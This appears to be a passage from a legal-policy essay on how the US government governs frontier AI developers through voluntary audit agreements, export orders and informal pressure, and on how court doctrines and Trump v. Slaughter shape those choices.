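The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These promises resemble the audit duties in the FRONTIER Act, but a company that missed a deadline would not break any law.

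### What a court could review

A developer would have little to challenge in either arrangement. The APA mainly lets courts review final agency action, which since *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) has meant, roughly, a completed decision that changes someone's legal rights or duties. A promise to hire an auditor does not meet this test if breaking it has no legal consequences. The President is also not an agency under the APA, so a challenger could not use that law against his decision to sign the Accord.

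The two doctrines don't help either, because both concern powers that Congress has delegated, and neither arrangement relies on one.

The companies have little reason to sue over something they agreed to. A rival that failed to become a trusted partner would have a reason, but it would have to prove that officials, not the developer, had shut it out, which can be hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the challengers could not trace their injuries to the officials.

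A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models, the FTC could bring a deception case. But the FTC would choose which broken promises to pursue, and since June the President has been able to remove its members at will.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may make requests of companies, argue with them and criticize them. The leading recent case on when such pressure violates the First Amendment is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Courts consider how the official spoke, whether the official had power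 over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Gorsuch's concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* gives an example that seems to meet all four tests. In September 2025 the chairman of the FCC, which licenses television stations, objected to remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and said of the broadcasters, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel the same day.

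The June order on frontier models sounds much more like a request. The following month, Jeffrey Kessler said his bureau had tools to use against developers who ignored the voluntary framework. That is closer to a threat, since the bureau had just used one of those tools against Anthropic. A developer that heard this might reasonably stop thinking of the 30 days as optional.

But *Vullo* protects speech. It would cover a threat meant to silence a developer's criticism of the government, much as Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon covered retaliation for such criticism, but it might not cover a demand for security tests. Outside the First Amendment, an official can usually warn a company about action the agency could lawfully take for the reason given. Whether the pressure is lawful then depends on whether the threatened action would be. If that action is an order under ECRA, a court may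 never properly decide whether it would be lawful.

Legal scholars disagree about whether this kind of pressure is a bad way to regulate. Tim Wu, in *Agency Threats* (2011), defended it for rapidly changing industries, where an agency does not yet know enough to write a good rule. Lars Noah criticized "administrative arm-twisting" in a 1997 article because agencies can use it to extract concessions that Congress never authorized them to demand. Both arguments apply to frontier AI, but Wu's is more persuasive when the arrangement is temporary than when it has no end date and its tests are classified.

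### Heath's chokepoint argument

The legal scholar Heath, writing in Just Security soon after the June order, sees the order as part of a wider practice of governing through chokepoints. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to control others' access to a crucial part of an economic or information network. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly organizes its work around such points, which it can use to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

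The point of control here is the release of a new model. The NSA can designate models through a secret process. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long partners will have early access, so the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Treasury and other agencies are to design the framework "with AI developers", and the order mentions no other group.

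Heath argues that companies would accept this because it protects the largest of them, which can present themselves as responsible partners of the government while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. As evidence of how the system might work, Heath cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to be well placed for trusted-partner status.

Unlike Olaizola Rosenblat, Heath thinks making the process mandatory would only entrench it. That is probably true of this process, because its tests are secret and the leading companies help write its rules. It is less clear for mandatory review in general, because a statute could require published criteria and let rejected companies appeal.

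The best reply to Heath is that companies can refuse and Congress can legislate. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February, and a judge later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated. Companies that sign can still support a law. Basu notes that the Accord refers to future "laws or regulations", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

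This reply works better for large companies than for small ones. Anthropic waited about six months for the judge's final ruling and then lost a parallel case in another court. A start-up that depended on one government contract might not survive that. Congress might face a veto, but it could do something useful without passing a full regulatory law. For example, a spending bill that the President needs could include a clause requiring the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners.

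### How far the doctrines are responsible

The timing of these arrangements does not prove that the doctrines caused them. An order that cites no statute could not impose binding duties on developers under any method of interpretation, so the major questions doctrine was not the only obstacle to a mandatory review in June. The President, who prefers light regulation, may not have wanted one anyway. Heath, too, treats the order as this administration's preferred way of governing, not as a response to losing in court.

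The Biden administration also obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, three months before it ordered mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act. Officials evidently use informal agreements even when they think a statute gives them authority, sometimes as a step towards binding rules.

Still, the doctrines probably affect the choice, because an administration that expects to lose in court has good reason to prefer the powers that judges examine least. A licensing regulation would take most of a year to write and would invite a lawsuit that the government would probably lose. An agreement takes much less time and gives almost nobody a reason to sue. The June export order is also hard to challenge, because ECRA exempts Commerce from most ordinary judicial review.

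Supporters of the doctrines should acknowledge this drawback, but it does not show that courts should let agencies claim more formal power. Formal power strengthens informal pressure, because an agency that could refuse a licence could get far more by hinting at a refusal than the President can by asking. If courts had accepted a broad licensing power under an old statute, developers might now face both the licence requirement and the private requests.

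### Control of the agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has often tried to limit a President's influence over regulation by giving power to officials he could not easily fire. The FTC has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the President could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

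On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commissioners exercise the President's executive power and must therefore answer to him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had protected FTC members. Courts had at first applied *Humphrey's* broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

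Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress and past Presidents had wisely kept some subjects, including nuclear energy and consumer product safety, at a distance from partisan politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her prediction that "chaos will follow", as well as Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, who found some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad".

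The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. In a separate case on the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The possible exception for the Fed rests on its resemblance to the early national banks, so it would hardly help an AI regulator.

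*Slaughter* changes nothing for measures run by the Department of Commerce, because Presidents could always fire the Secretary. It matters for the FTC and for any proposed independent AI commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The President could now dismiss its members for refusing a license to a company he favored or granting one to a company he disliked. Developers could still rely on the statute's criteria and the courts for protection, but no longer on the commissioners being secure in their jobs.

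Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about what happens when one person controls every agency. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might fend off an FCC investigation and then face an FTC rule against one of its business practices, a workplace-safety proceeding, or prosecution for a crime that the SEC had just created. Frontier developers are even more exposed, since many also want defense contracts and permission to export. But the old removal protections would not have helped Anthropic in 2026, because neither the Pentagon nor Commerce is an independent agency.

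### Whether that justifies stricter limits on delegation

Gorsuch calls for firmer enforcement of both doctrines partly because, he argues, Congress might never have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. He points out that his dissenting colleagues also consider the removal protections central to Congress's choice. He also repeats his warning from the tariff case that a President can veto a bill that would take the power back.

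The Pacific Legal Foundation agrees that *Slaughter* leaves much to be done about the broad powers Congress has delegated. The Manhattan Institute's *Gorsuch's Con-jority Opinion in Slaughter* suggests that the concurrence may be central to future separation-of-powers law.

The commentary site Balls & Strikes objects that the Court created this problem and that Gorsuch would solve it by taking away agencies' authority to make and enforce regulations. Gorsuch agrees that the Court bears some of the responsibility, and he treats that as a reason for it to help repair the damage. A reply in Just Security calls his position "profoundly anti-democratic" because it subordinates the most politically responsive branch to the least responsive one. It calls on Congress to reassert its authority over the bureaucracy through reforms, and suggests revisiting the President's emergency powers.

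Gorsuch's argument is strongest against statutes that grant broad power with little guidance. Suppose Congress told a new AI commission to license frontier models "in the public interest". A President who controlled the commission could favor his supporters' companies, and a judge would have little basis in the statute for checking those decisions. That is a good reason for Congress to write a narrower standard, even if the Court never requires one.

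The President's ability to veto a repeal of delegated power is a weaker reason for the Court to tighten the nondelegation doctrine, because Congress can address that problem in a new law by including an expiry date. If a licensing power lapsed after three years, the President would need Congress's agreement to keep it and could not preserve it with a veto. Expiry dates in new laws would not help with the many older statutes that lack them, which are Gorsuch's main concern.

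A stricter doctrine would also leave much of the President's influence over AI intact. Gorsuch and Justice Thomas would both relax it in foreign affairs, at least in part, and voluntary agreements do not depend on delegated power. The Court might therefore strike down a domestic licensing law that required hearings and written reasons, while the President kept his export orders and private arrangements with developers. Congress could restrain him more effectively by giving courts full power to review ECRA orders against AI models, although he could veto that bill too.
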